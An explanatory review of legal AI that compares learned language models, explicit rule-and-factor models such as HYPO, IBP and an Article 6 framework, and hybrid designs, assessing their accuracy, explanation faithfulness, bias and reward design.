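where v(T) is the model's score when only the phrases in T are visible and |S| is the number of phrases in S. Suppose, with invented figures, that the score for "violation" is 0 with both "in custody" and "bruises" hidden, 1 with either one visible, and 3 with both. The interaction between them is 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1, because the pair adds one point more than the two phrases do separately. The full method also fits "or" interactions, which take effect when any phrase in the set is visible.

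A group of 16 legal experts and volunteers labelled each phrase as relevant, irrelevant or forbidden. In one real case, Andy chased Charlie with an axe and bit him, causing a slight injury, and Bob then killed Charlie with a shovel. For the verdict on Andy, "bit" is relevant and "morning" is irrelevant, while "with a shovel" and "death" are forbidden because they describe what Bob did. SaulLM, a model trained on English legal texts, correctly favoured assault. "Slightly injured" added 0.47 to the score and "bit" added 0.33, but "with a shovel" added 0.93 and "death" subtracted 1.04. Only 41.5% of the total strength of the interactions was legally reliable, compared with 44.5% for BAI-Law, a model trained on Chinese legal texts.

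Chen, Huang and colleagues tested four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 100 cases per task and reported that over half of the interactions were legally unreasonable or wrong. In the axe case, for example, SaulLM linked a weapon to a charge regardless of who held it, but a written argument for convicting Andy would probably not mention Bob's shovel.

The share of unreliable interactions is less dependable than the individual examples, because it adds up the sizes of the effects and ignores their signs. "With a shovel" and "death" together contribute 1.97 to the unreliable total, though their combined effect on the score is only −0.11. By the paper's count, more than 60% of the effects cancel out in this way.

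The measure can also miss a serious error. In a robbery case, changing the victim's occupation from judge to volunteer changed SaulLM's answer from "robbery" to "not mentioned". Yet the measure counted over 80% of the interaction strength as reliable in both versions. It counts an "and" interaction as reliable if the interaction contains one relevant phrase and no forbidden one, so it accepted a combination of the victim's occupation, "a day's work" and "belongings".

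Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that their interactions reproduce all 1,024 scores exactly. That alone doesn't show that the network works this way, because any list of 1,024 scores can take this form. Their stronger argument is that a small number of interactions accounts for most of the result. The score measures how readily a model gives the judgment immediately after the case text, with no written reasoning in between, so the study provides little evidence about models that reason at length first. The researchers aim to illustrate types of error and don't try to cover the law as a whole.

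### What lawyers' ratings measure

Some researchers ask lawyers to rate generated explanations, as Nair and Anish (2026) did in *Vichara* for a system that handles Indian appeals. A language model extracts the individual decisions in a case document, keeps those of the court hearing the appeal and summarises its ruling. It then compares this ruling with what the appellant wanted and labels the appeal granted or dismissed. Because the document contains the court's own decisions, this is closer to identifying an outcome than to forecasting one.

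The system writes its explanation only after it has predicted the outcome, and it uses that prediction as one of the inputs, so the explanation can't have produced the outcome. The explanation has five sections, including the applicable law and the reasoning, and resembles a short judgment.

Three advocates with seven to eight years of experience rated 25 explanations from each of four models on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, scored highest, with 4.57 for clarity, 4.96 for linking and 4.37 for usefulness. The advocates' ratings agreed well.

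"Linking" means how well the explanation connects the facts and the law to the predicted outcome, whether or not the prediction is right. With GPT-4o mini, the system was right in about 81% of cases, so if the 25 explanations were typical, about five defended the wrong result. The 75 ratings averaged 4.96 out of 5, which is three points short of the maximum total. Even if all three points were lost on those five explanations, those five would still have averaged 4.8. So the system can apparently connect the facts and the law to a wrong outcome about as well as to a right one.

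Under the guidelines, the advocates were to judge an explanation's usefulness by whether it would help a lawyer understand the reasoning behind the AI's decision. They could not know this, because they saw only the case document, the outcome and the explanation, none of which shows what the model relied on.

Automatic scores are no substitute for expert ratings. Qwen2.5-7B came first on most measures of overlap with expert-written explanations, but the advocates rated it more than a point below GPT-4o mini on every criterion. Medvedeva (2025), in *Law is ready for AI, but is AI ready for law?*, criticises such measures for rewarding surface similarity and warns that generated reasoning may be "persuasive but legally empty". She adds that expert ratings are more rigorous but costly and subjective.

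For newer models, "legally empty" is often too harsh. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), 16 professors answered 40 questions on contract law and then graded answers without knowing whether each came from a colleague or a model. They preferred the AI answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons, according to Toohey's *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (2026). *Invitation to cheat*, in Scottish Legal News, reports that they also flagged AI answers as potentially misleading or harmful far less often than colleagues' answers. The professors judged the quality of the answers but had no evidence of how the models produced them.

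Researchers can measure the quality of an explanation separately from its faithfulness. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) compressed models to reduce the resources needed to run them, then tested their explanations on general tasks. Ratings of trustworthiness and coherence by 48 readers fell by up to 8.5%. Faithfulness, measured with tests such as planted biases, fell by up to 3.9%. Larger models preserved faithfulness better than smaller ones, but they did not clearly preserve the quality of their explanations better.

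### Checking the argument instead of the model

A lawyer can reply that an argument is good if it cites the correct rule, reports the facts accurately and reaches a valid conclusion, whatever produced it. Appeal courts review a judge's reasons without access to the judge's thoughts. In a lecture covered in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the legal scholar Eric Posner pointed to a gap between how judges publicly justify decisions and how they make them.

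This reply has become stronger as the models have improved. The classifiers that An and colleagues tested in 2022 often predicted the same charge even after the description of the criminal act was removed, and they gave no reasons that a lawyer could correct. In a benchmark by the Australian law firm Allens, models' average score for legal substance rose from 1.92 out of 5 in 2024 to 4.3 in 2025. OpenAI's o3 earned grades from A+ to B on University of Maryland law exams, graded on the same curve as the students, though the later GPT-5.5 was not noticeably better, according to the ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?*.

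Checking the argument works best where the law settles the answer. If a judge could lawfully impose either 36 or 48 months, a model can write a sound justification for either sentence, and that justification won't show why the model chose it over the other. Irrelevant attributes changed sentences in the JudiFair tests, but a reader who saw only one version of a case would have had no reason to suspect this. Chen, Huang and colleagues similarly argue that hidden patterns can determine which of several acceptable judgments is chosen, and so intrude on the judge's discretion.

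An explanation may also be accurate in every sentence but omit a fact that favours the other side, so a lawyer has to know the case file to notice the omission. To find out whether a legally irrelevant detail affected the model's decision, the lawyer has to change the detail and run the model again.

### Models and human judges

Experiments that compare models with judges also vary a fact that should not matter and observe the decision, so they don't depend on anyone's stated reasons. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied whether the materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

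Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o, but sympathy did not. The federal judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students who took part in the same experiment resembled GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried various prompts but could not make the model act more like the judges.

In a follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. The case, as described in the Lawtee blog post *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, involves a passenger who is injured in an accident while getting a lift from a friend. Posner and Saran varied how sympathetic the parties were, where the accident happened, and whether the applicable law was a fixed rule or a flexible standard. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while the judges were inconsistent and sometimes made legal or factual errors.

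"Correct" here means following the law as written. Under a flexible standard, a judge who departs from the expected answer may be using discretion the law allows. Posner also sees the resemblance to students as a possible weakness and asks in his lecture whether anyone would want law students as judges. In a close case, he would rather have a human in effect "flip the coin", because people could then argue about the decision.

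Both experiments show that a model can ignore one kind of irrelevant information in one kind of case. Other irrelevant information may still affect it, as with the "virtuous victim" effect in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*. The role a prompt assigns to the model may matter too. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) gave models the profiles of different jurors and had them follow a simulated criminal trial. The models' early impressions tended to persist, and ideology or affinity with the defendant influenced their decisions. This is weaker evidence that the models themselves are biased, because a model playing a juror with strong views may be following its instructions.

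*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) found that every model's sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The paper suggests that properly prompted models can be more accurate than judges. But a program that always gave the judges' average would score perfectly on this benchmark, and it would reproduce any bias the judges shared.

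Agreement between models doesn't prove accuracy either. Models trained on similar text may agree because they make the same mistake. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that people disagree about legal tasks much more than models do, but it also cites an earlier study in which three models differed from the average human answer by 19.7 to 24.1 percentage points, about as much as a typical person did (21 to 23 points).

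### Are language models still purely data-driven?

Large language models learn from much more than past cases and their outcomes, so they are not purely data-driven in the sense used so far. Their training text also includes statutes, textbooks, commentary and the reasoning in judgments. A model can therefore learn from a statute or textbook that theft requires intent, without having to infer the rule from thousands of convictions.

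But the model learned the rule from text, along with everything else that tends to accompany a verdict, and no built-in step makes the model apply it. Training determines how much each of these counts, and further training on outcomes can strengthen the wrong patterns. After *PROSE* trained Qwen3-8B on verdicts, the model affirmed unproven charges more often, even though its earlier general training had included far more than cases and labels.

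Legal commentary is also a record of what lawyers say about deciding cases. Posner calls it the "official story" of law, and notes that models learn it without access to the motives and institutions behind actual decisions. A similar dispute concerns the meaning of words. In a case about whether installing a trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, Judge Kevin Newsom argued that models can show how ordinary people use a word because they are trained on so much ordinary English. Purushothama, Min and colleagues reply in *Prompting from the bench* (2025) that models probably draw more on what people say about language than on how they use it.

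One experiment tested 14 downloadable models and GPT-4 on 138 insurance disputes, wording each question in nine ways, for instance by asking "no or yes" instead of "yes or no". These changes could lead the models to very different conclusions, and their answers correlated at best moderately with those of 1,338 people who judged the same disputes. The models are now old, but the experiment shows why a large amount of relevant training text does not establish that a model will apply a legal term consistently.

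## What do explicit models of legal rules and factors offer?

In an explicit model, a person writes down each legal requirement and a program has to apply it, so a reader can follow every step to the outcome. A language model may not check whether the accused intended to steal, even if it was trained on a textbook on theft. Researchers have worked on explicit models since the 1970s, mostly for narrow areas of law such as trade secrets.

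### Rules with exceptions

Statutes often consist of definitions, which translate easily into rules. Under the UK's Theft Act 1968, a person commits theft by dishonestly appropriating property that belongs to someone else, with the intention of permanently depriving the owner of it. A program can store this as:

theft if dishonesty AND appropriation AND property AND belonging to another AND intention to deprive permanently

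Sections 2 to 6 of the Act define these terms, so each becomes the conclusion of a further rule. A pioneering program of the 1980s treated the British Nationality Act this way. *From Formal Models to Practical Tools* (Atkinson, Collenette and colleagues, 2021) describes how a program of this kind gathers the facts by questioning the user, applies the rules and explains the result.

A model also needs rules for exceptions and for points that a case does not mention. *Evaluating an Approach to Reasoning with Cases Using Abstract Dialectical Frameworks* (Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2015) gives an ordered list of tests for whether a defendant used the plaintiff's secret. The program accepts the claim of use if the two products are identical or if it finds one of two other signs of use. Otherwise, it rejects the claim if the defendant developed the information independently. If nothing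 in the case bears on the question, it accepts the claim, because courts seldom discuss a point that nobody disputes.

### Factors that favour one side

Legal rules eventually rely on terms that have no exact definition. The Restatement of Torts, a summary of American common law, for example, does not define a trade secret exactly but lists considerations, such as the owner's measures to guard the information and the ease with which others could properly duplicate it. These considerations can support opposite conclusions. In *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery* (1987), an Alabama court gave more weight to the plaintiff's security measures than to the ease of copying.

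A factor represents such a consideration as a stereotyped fact pattern that favours one side on a legal issue but can be outweighed by other factors. The idea comes from HYPO, a program that Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley presented in 1987. According to *HYPO'S Legacy* (Bench-Capon, 2017), HYPO compared 33 trade secret cases along 13 dimensions, most of them scales that favour the plaintiff at one end and the defendant at the other. Its successor CATO, which taught law students to argue from cases, used 26 factors, 13 for each side, that are either present or absent.

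HYPO and CATO produce arguments in three steps. One side cites a similar past case that was decided in its favor. The opponent points out differences between the two cases and cites counterexamples. The first side then distinguishes the counterexamples and tries to show that its weaknesses aren't fatal.

### Connecting factors to an outcome

To predict who wins, a program also needs to know how the issues combine. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) treats issues as necessary and sufficient conditions for the outcome, while factors only weigh for or against an issue. Issue-based prediction (IBP), which Ashley and Brüninghaus (2009), in *Automatically classifying case texts and predicting outcomes*, joined to a program for reading cases, combines five issues:

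claim succeeds = (value ∧ secrecy) ∧ (improper means ∨ (confidential relationship ∧ use))

The information must be valuable and the plaintiff must have tried to keep it secret. The defendant must also have obtained it improperly, or used it after receiving it in confidence.

An abstract dialectical framework is a general way to write such structures. It consists of statements, links that show which statements depend on which, and an acceptance condition for each statement. The condition determines whether to accept the statement for every combination of accepted and rejected statements directly below it. If there are three statements directly below, the condition must cover eight combinations. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues put CATO's factors at the bottom, the issues above them and the outcome at the top.

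### A trade secret case by hand

In *Dynamics Research Corp. v. Analytic Sciences Corp.* (1980), a Massachusetts case, one company accused another of misappropriating its product information. *Modeling Purposive Legal Argumentation and Case Outcome Prediction Using Argument Schemes* (Grabmair, 2016) lists five factors in the case. Three favour the plaintiff: its product was unique, it took security measures, and the defendant had signed a nondisclosure agreement. Two favour the defendant: the agreement didn't specify which information was confidential, and the plaintiff had disclosed its information in a public forum.

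IBP first sorts the factors by issue. If all the factors on an issue favour one side, that side wins it. If they conflict, the program looks for past cases with the same combination and checks who won them.

| Issue | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant | Past cases with all these factors | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Unique product | Public disclosure | *National Rejectors* (defendant won) | Defendant |
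| Secrecy | Security measures, nondisclosure agreement | Public disclosure | *Motorola*, *Hallmark*, *CMI*, *Jostens* (defendant won all four) | Defendant |
| Confidential relationship | Nondisclosure agreement | None | None needed | Plaintiff |

Without value and secrecy there is no trade secret, so the claim fails even though the plaintiff wins on confidentiality. The explanation is that the plaintiff took precautions but then disclosed the information publicly, and defendants won every past case in the collection where both happened. The defendant did win *Dynamics*.

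The plaintiff could contest each step, starting with the facts. It could argue that the public disclosure revealed only part of what it wanted to protect. If so, the disclosure factor should be removed, and the plaintiff would then win all three issues.

It could also challenge the links between factors and issues. IBP counts public disclosure against both value and secrecy, but Grabmair's version counts it only against secrecy, which would leave no factor against the plaintiff on value. Grabmair's version also counts the vague wording of the agreement against the plaintiff on confidentiality, while IBP does not. Winning on value alone would help the plaintiff little, because losing on secrecy would still defeat the claim.

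The plaintiff in *Dynamics* therefore most needs to challenge the four precedents on secrecy. *Jostens* was decided after *Dynamics*, so nobody could have cited it at the time. In *Motorola* and *CMI*, competitors already knew the information. That leaves *Hallmark*, where the plaintiff also had a noncompetition agreement and still lost. The plaintiff in *Dynamics* could reply that its product was unique, a factor missing from *Hallmark*. But IBP doesn't count uniqueness under secrecy, so the plaintiff would have to argue that the model separates secrecy too strictly from the issue where uniqueness does count.

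### Accuracy on trade secret cases

Grabmair's own model, also described in *Predicting trade secret case outcomes using argument schemes* (2017), allows that kind of argument. Each factor affects one or more of four interests: the plaintiff's property, the plaintiff's confidentiality, fair competition, and the public's use of public information. The program learns 55 weights for these effects from past cases. It then builds arguments for both sides, for example that information is so valuable that weaker efforts to keep it secret should suffice. It predicts a win for the plaintiff if its confidence exceeds 0.5.

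The table compares the models with naive Bayes, a simple statistical method that combines the evidence from each factor as if the factors were independent. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues report the original IBP results on 186 cases. Grabmair used 121 cases in which each side had at least one factor, and tested either by leaving out one case at a time or by dividing the cases into five parts (accuracy in %):

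| Model | 186 cases | 121 cases, leaving out one | 121 cases, five parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.4 | 81.0 | 72.5 |
| Grabmair's model, citing any training case | | 79.3 | 77.9 |
| Grabmair's model, citing only earlier cases | | 84.3 | 82.1 |
| Naive Bayes | 86.5 | 84.3 | 85.1 |
| Always "plaintiff" | | 61.2 | 61.2 |

IBP's original lead over naive Bayes was nine cases. Grabmair rebuilt IBP from incomplete documentation and reached only 85.4% on 185 cases, so the lead may not be real. IBP also relied on "knockout factors", which its developers chose after finding that they almost always decided a case. When Grabmair switched off the part that uses them and let the program abstain instead, accuracy on the 121 cases fell to 58.7%, lower than the accuracy of always answering "plaintiff".

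These results give no evidence that legal argument makes predictions more accurate. But experts had already done much of the legal analysis for naive Bayes by reducing each case to its factors, which also prevented it from learning from a comma or the name of a city. On this small collection, choosing the factors apparently mattered more for accuracy than reasoning with them, but the reasoning provides an argument that the losing side can answer.

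Grabmair did not test the differences for statistical significance because the collection is small and its compilers chose cases to cover the issues instead of sampling at random. The weights are also uncertain. Over 121 training runs, each leaving out a different case, the weight for how a noncompetition agreement protects confidentiality varied across almost the whole range from 0 to 1. The program can therefore make a legally sensible argument while giving one of its reasons a nearly arbitrary weight.

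### A model of the right to a fair trial

Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023), in *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases*, built an abstract dialectical framework for Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Its 35 questions lead to five issues: whether the applicant is a victim, whether the complaint is admissible, whether the case was fair and public, whether the national court presumed the applicant innocent, and whether the applicant had the minimum rights of defence. The program prints its finding at each step and reports no violation if the answers satisfy all five issues.

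Collenette and colleagues answered the questions for 30 judgments, half with a violation and half without, and the program gave the Court's result in 29. It also got the right result in all ten cases from an earlier test. They report 97% accuracy over 40 cases, but *Khanustaranov v. Russia* is in both sets, so there were 39 different cases.

They compare this with the 84% that Aletras and colleagues' word-count model achieved on 80 Article 6 cases. The comparison is misleading because the answers came from finished judgments, which contain the Court's findings. Someone who reads in a judgment that proceedings lasted too long will answer "no" to the question about reasonable time, and the program will report a violation. The 15 cases without a violation were easier still, since the program reports a violation only if an answer reveals a defect. The test is useful for showing that the model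 combines the Court's separate findings correctly, but it provides little evidence of how well the model forecasts.

Collenette and colleagues traced the one error, in *Karanović v. Bosnia and Herzegovina*, to a single answer, which wrongly recorded that the government had caused no unreasonable delay. Correcting that answer corrects the result. With a neural network, finding the cause of one error can require a separate research project.

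### Irrelevant features and changes in the law

The city name "Kharkiv", paragraph numbers, the word "represented" and the applicant's race can't affect the Article 6 program, because none of its questions mention them. Someone would have to add such a feature deliberately, and anyone who read the model would see it. This is a stronger guarantee than training a network to ignore a list of suspect words, since it also covers signals nobody has thought of.

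The guarantee applies only to the reasoning that follows the answers. If a user believes police officers more readily than an applicant from a minority, that prejudice can determine the answer to "Was there equality of arms?" The program will then give a clear explanation that omits the prejudice. To detect this, researchers could give several users versions of the same file that differ only in the applicant's background.

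Developers can also update an explicit model on the day a change in the law takes effect, without waiting for new judgments to train it on. Collenette and colleagues contrast this with JURI Says, a website that applies a learned model to new Strasbourg cases. Its overall accuracy had fallen to 59% by July 2022, which they attribute partly to changes in the law. But its monthly accuracy ranged from 49% to 87%, and the law doesn't change that fast, so other causes must have contributed.

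Someone still has to update an explicit model when the law changes. Collenette and colleagues also built a program that advises whether an application to the Court is admissible. It asks whether the applicant applied within six months of the final national decision, but in February 2022, before the paper appeared, Protocol 15 to the Convention had shortened the limit to four months. The correction is easy, but three separate questions mention the limit, and missing one would leave the program inconsistent.

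Collenette and colleagues argue that changing one part of the framework has no unwanted effects elsewhere, because each statement depends only on those directly below it. But one factor can affect several statements. In *Goldberg v. Medtronic*, the court held that Medtronic couldn't escape its duty of confidence by pointing to lawful sources it hadn't used. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues' first program wrongly predicted that Medtronic would win, because the plaintiff had disclosed the information publicly. Under the program's published rules, that disclosure defeats the plaintiff on both value and secrecy, so adding the court's exception in only one place would leave the prediction wrong.

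### Questions only a judge can settle

Medvedeva and McBride object that the Article 6 program can't predict anything until the user has supplied part of the decision. Some of its questions are fairly factual, such as whether the authorities informed the accused in the correct language. Only a judge can authoritatively answer others, such as whether the proceedings took a reasonable time or whether the complaint is well founded, and the whole dispute may be about them.

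Collenette and colleagues reply that every system needs someone to describe the case. A learned model relies on a description of the facts written by a judge or court employee, and answering structured questions takes no more expertise than writing that description. This is a fair point about effort, but it doesn't help an applicant whose case is still open, because no judge has yet described the facts or answered the questions.

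The applicant's lawyer could answer the questions instead, but a small chance of error on each question adds up over a whole case. Suppose a case depends on ten disputed questions and the lawyer predicts each of the court's answers correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all ten predictions will be right in only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of such cases. When there was no violation, a single wrong answer often reverses the result.

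The program is more useful for conditional questions. A lawyer can enter both possible answers to a disputed point and see whether the outcome changes. If the complaint succeeds whether or not the delay was reasonable, the lawyer doesn't need to spend much of the hearing on the delay. This is legal analysis more than forecasting, and the user doesn't need to know what the judge will decide.

### The cost of encoding the law

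Experts have to read cases one at a time to identify their factors. Brüninghaus and Ashley write in *Toward Adding Knowledge to Learning Algorithms for Indexing Legal Cases* that this work has slowed the development and spread of factor-based systems. HYPO used 33 cases and IBP 186, whereas Chalkidis and colleagues trained and tested their networks on about 11,500. Researchers are trying to automate the work, and Staliūnaitė and colleagues mention 735 expert-labeled Article 6 cases that can serve as training data.

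Collenette and colleagues avoided much of the effort by building their models from the Court's own guides for lawyers, with the help of a specialist. This works for a court that publishes good guides, but someone still has to answer the program's questions for each new case. Admissibility is a sensible target because the Court rejects about 90% of applications at that stage and the criteria are more formal. Fourteen lawyers who tried the program mostly found it useful and expected it to save time, though some wanted a shorter checklist and references to leading cases. The study doesn't report how often the program's advice was right.

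The first version of a model is also likely to contain mistakes. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues' program decided 25 of 32 trade secret cases correctly, only three more than it would have by always answering "plaintiff". Five of its seven errors came from one rule, which treated information as available elsewhere whenever competitors could have worked it out from the product, and gave the plaintiff no way to answer. Softening that rule could correct most of the errors, but testing whether the softer rule was right would require new cases.

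### Vague, mistaken and biased rules

Breaking a vague term into smaller questions helps only up to a point, because the smaller questions can also be vague. One example is whether others could easily duplicate a product. In *Technicon Data Systems v. Curtis 1000* (1984), more than 2,000 hours of work had still not produced a fully functional copy, so the court held that the trade secret was not readily ascertainable. A model can store this as a precedent or a threshold, but it can't determine the answer for a copy that took 600 hours. If a program returns a definite result anyway, that result depends on a hidden choice by its developer.

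Courts also don't always treat the elements of a claim as separate requirements, so a strict rule may make the law look more clear-cut than it is in practice. In *Allen* (1958), the plaintiff had taken no security measures but won, apparently because the product was unique and gave a competitive advantage. The accuracy of Grabmair's model fell from 79.3% to 69.4% when it had to decide each issue in isolation.

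A rule can also be plainly wrong. Article 6 allows a court to exclude the public from a trial, for instance to protect a child, but generally requires it to pronounce the judgment publicly. Let *r* mean that there is a good reason for privacy, *h* that the hearing was public and *j* that the judgment was public. The condition that Collenette and colleagues print for this part of the model simplifies to:

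(¬r ∧ h ∧ j) ∨ (r ∧ ¬h ∧ ¬j)

If a court closes the hearing to protect a child and then announces its judgment publicly, neither half of the condition is true, and the model classifies the case as a violation even though Article 6 expressly permits this. A better condition would be j ∧ (h ∨ r). The reported accuracy of 97% did not reveal this problem, just as high accuracy did not reveal the missing conditions in Steging and colleagues' networks. But in the explicit model, anyone who knows the law and some logic can find the mistake by reading one line and correct it without retraining.

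Bias in the law itself is harder to find by reading a model's rules. A program that applied the Czech school tests in *D.H. and Others* would have given every Roma child an explanation that contained only test results. With an explicit model, critics can see which rule to challenge, but they still have to compare that rule's effects on different groups.

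## Does adding legal knowledge to learned models solve the problem?

An explicit model can't read a case file, so a person has to answer its questions. A learned model can read the file, but its prediction may depend on the name of a city. A hybrid model joins learned components with explicit legal rules, factors or concepts. Developers can add the legal knowledge at four points:

| Where the knowledge enters | What developers add | What it can block | What it leaves |
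|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The relevant articles of a statute | Mixing up outcomes that belong to different articles | Irrelevant details in the facts, and leakage if the judge chose the articles |
| Labels | Elements or factors marked by experts | Learning only which details accompany the verdict | Details that accompany a factor |
| Training objective | A reward or penalty based on legal relations | Combinations that make no legal sense, such as a charge the cited article doesn't support | Coherent answers based on a misreading of the facts |
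| Rule layer | A program that decides from extracted factors | Any influence on the outcome that doesn't pass through a factor | Wrong factors |

### Statutes as input

The simplest option is to give the model the law along with the facts. Salaün, Langlais and Benyekhlef (2021), in *Exploiting Domain-Specific Knowledge for Judgment Prediction is no Panacea*, tried this on 544,857 decisions by Quebec's housing tribunal, which settles disputes between landlords and tenants. They used CamemBERT, a French version of BERT, to predict which of 23 rulings each decision contained, such as an eviction or the end of a lease.

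They added the articles of the Civil Code in three forms. The first was a bare list of the articles that applied. The second represented each article by its position in the code, so that articles in the same subsection had similar numbers. The third was the full text. The table gives F1 scores, except for the third column, which is the percentage of decisions with every ruling right:

| Input | Macro-F1 | All rulings right | "Tenant ordered to pay rent" | "Tribunal upholds past ruling" |
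|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 59.4 | 63.9 | 69.0 | 38.9 |
| Facts and list of articles | 62.6 | 67.0 | 90.7 | 42.5 |
| Facts and position in the code | 63.2 | 66.4 | 88.0 | 42.9 |
| Facts and text of the articles | 61.1 | 66.7 | 91.3 | 16.3 |

Only the last version contains what the law requires, and it improved macro-F1 the least. A list of article numbers alone worked better, although a model can learn from it only which numbers accompany which rulings. Among rulings that appear in at least 1% of decisions, the largest gain was for orders to pay rent, which are strongly correlated with article 1973. That article covers the judge's choice between ending a lease and ordering the tenant to pay. Salaün and colleagues conclude that articles help mainly with common rulings and rulings closely tied to a particular article, and that the models would be unusable for advising people with less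 typical disputes.

Even these gains probably overstate how much the articles would help predict a pending case, because they were the articles the judge had cited in the same decision, and a tenant awaiting a verdict doesn't know which ones the judge will cite. Salaün and colleagues deleted every paragraph that cited an article, since the legal analysis could hint at the verdict, but then gave the model the citations separately.

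Models of Strasbourg cases can avoid this problem by using the articles that the applicant invokes. Adding the text of the relevant article made Xu and colleagues' models more accurate but barely increased their agreement with the experts' highlights. The models may therefore have used the text mainly to identify the article and its violation rate. Santosh, Ichim and Grabmair tried to prevent this by training their model to conceal the article's identity.

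Another approach is to train a language model to memorise statutes. *LegalOne* (2026) first trains its model to complete a provision from its name or number, and only later to analyse cases and predict judgments. This order is meant to avoid mistakes in the statute's text, which can spread to every later step. Memorisation can prevent invented provisions, but reciting a provision correctly doesn't show that the model applies it.

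### Constraints on training

Developers can also change how the model learns. Chen and colleagues' CASAM, which limits the attention between words that no grammatical triple connects, is an example. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Development of Large Language Models from the Causal Perspective* (2024), give the formula:

S′ = αS + (1 − α)(S ⊙ A)

S contains the attention scores for each pair of words, A contains 1 where a triple connects the pair and 0 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies the two tables entry by entry, and α is between 0 and 1. For an unconnected pair, the new score is α times the old one. If α is 0.5, a score of 4 falls to 2, which weakens the connection as intended. But attention scores can also be negative, and a score of −4 rises to −2. The network then makes each weight proportional to e raised to the score, so this pair's weight grows about sevenfold relative to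 that of a pair whose score stays the same. The constraint therefore doesn't reliably reduce attention between unconnected words, even if the triples are legally relevant.

Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, use a constraint with more legal content. They want a language model to reason about Chinese criminal cases in four steps: facts, article, charge and sentence. A larger model first writes such reasoning for about 240,000 cases, with the real judgment in view, and a smaller model learns to imitate it. Reinforcement learning follows. The smaller model writes several answers to each case, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. The reward is

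0.75 × correctness + 0.0625 × completeness + 0.1875 × consistency

Correctness mostly compares the answer with the real articles, charge and sentence. Completeness checks that all four steps are present and not too short. Consistency is the average of three scores:

- **Facts to article:** the probability that a naive Bayes classifier, trained on past cases, assigns to the cited articles.
- **Article to charge:** a table entry of 2 if the article directly governs the charge, 1 if the link is indirect and 0 if there is none, divided by 2.
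- **Charge to sentence:** how close the sentence is to the usual range for that charge in the training data.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, were:

| Stage | Charge F1 | Sentence score | Consistency | Right change after a decisive edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.573 | 0.211 | 0.267 | 43% |
| After imitation | 0.871 | 0.422 | 0.681 | 61% |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.928 | 0.551 | 0.806 | 83% |

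For a single case, a sentence score of 0.422 corresponds to an error of about 29% of the real term, and a score of 0.551 to about 20%. In a smaller model, removing the consistency reward lowered the sentence score from 0.536 to 0.481 but lowered charge F1 only from 0.921 to 0.908, so the reward helped mainly with sentencing.

The rise in consistency is weak evidence by itself, because training rewarded it directly. Kang and colleagues therefore had three legal experts rate the reasoning in 800 cases without knowing which system had written it. The rank correlation between the automatic scores and the experts' ratings was 0.64 for charge to sentence, 0.67 for facts to article, 0.71 for article to charge and 0.72 for the whole chain. The scores partly agree with the experts' judgment, but even the highest correlation leaves nearly half the variation in rank unexplained. The experts also rated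 only the written steps, and the system may not have used those steps to reach its verdict.

The last column of the table is better evidence on that point. Legal collaborators edited one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the quantity of drugs or the severity of an injury, and checked whether the article, charge or sentence changed as the law requires. The standard version of JPO got 83% of these cases right, while a version whose teacher worked backwards from the verdict to write its explanations got 60%. Both had the same cases and verdicts, so the difference must come from how the teacher wrote the reasoning. The test included no irrelevant edits, such as changing only the city, so it can't show whether those would also change the model's answer.

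The consistency scores can reinforce patterns in past decisions. If a district's name often accompanies a certain article, the naive Bayes classifier may give that article a higher probability whenever the name appears. The score for sentence length is highest at the average. If the mean sentence for a charge is 36 months, with a standard deviation of 12, a sentence of 36 months scores 1, while one of 12 months scores e⁻², or about 0.14, even if strong mitigating facts make it the right sentence. The effect is limited because this score makes up only about 6% of the total reward and the reward for correctness counteracts it.

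Acquittals are a more serious problem. An answer that names no article and no charge scores zero on both parts of the correctness reward and on all three measures of consistency. The reward therefore discourages the model from acquitting a defendant, whatever the facts are. Many earlier models could not answer "none" because their datasets contained only convictions, and this training objective has the same bias towards conviction.

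### Deciding from extracted factors

A rule layer gives the strictest guarantee, because the text can affect the outcome only through the factors. Ashley and Brüninghaus built an early system of this kind, SMILE+IBP. SMILE reads a description of a trade secret dispute and detects the factors, and IBP predicts the winner from them. They found that SMILE worked better when they replaced the names in each case with roles such as "plaintiff", which also prevents SMILE from relying on a company's name.

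IBP was right more than 90% of the time when people marked the factors. Its accuracy fell below 70% when SMILE marked them, according to *Annotated insights into legal reasoning*, a later paper on labelled Strasbourg cases. IBP's rules were the same in both tests, so the loss came from the factors. Its accuracy with SMILE's factors was not far above the 61% achieved by always answering "plaintiff" on Grabmair's selection of trade secret cases, although that selection was smaller and excluded some one-sided cases.

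A missed factor doesn't always harm the same side. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) explains that in CATO the defendant has to show that the information was not a trade secret, while the plaintiff has to show that the defendant misappropriated it. If a rule layer treats an undetected factor as absent, the side that needed that factor can fail to prove its point because the program misread the text. The plaintiff may win an issue it should lose if the program misses a public disclosure, and the defendant may escape liability if it misses a bribe to an employee.

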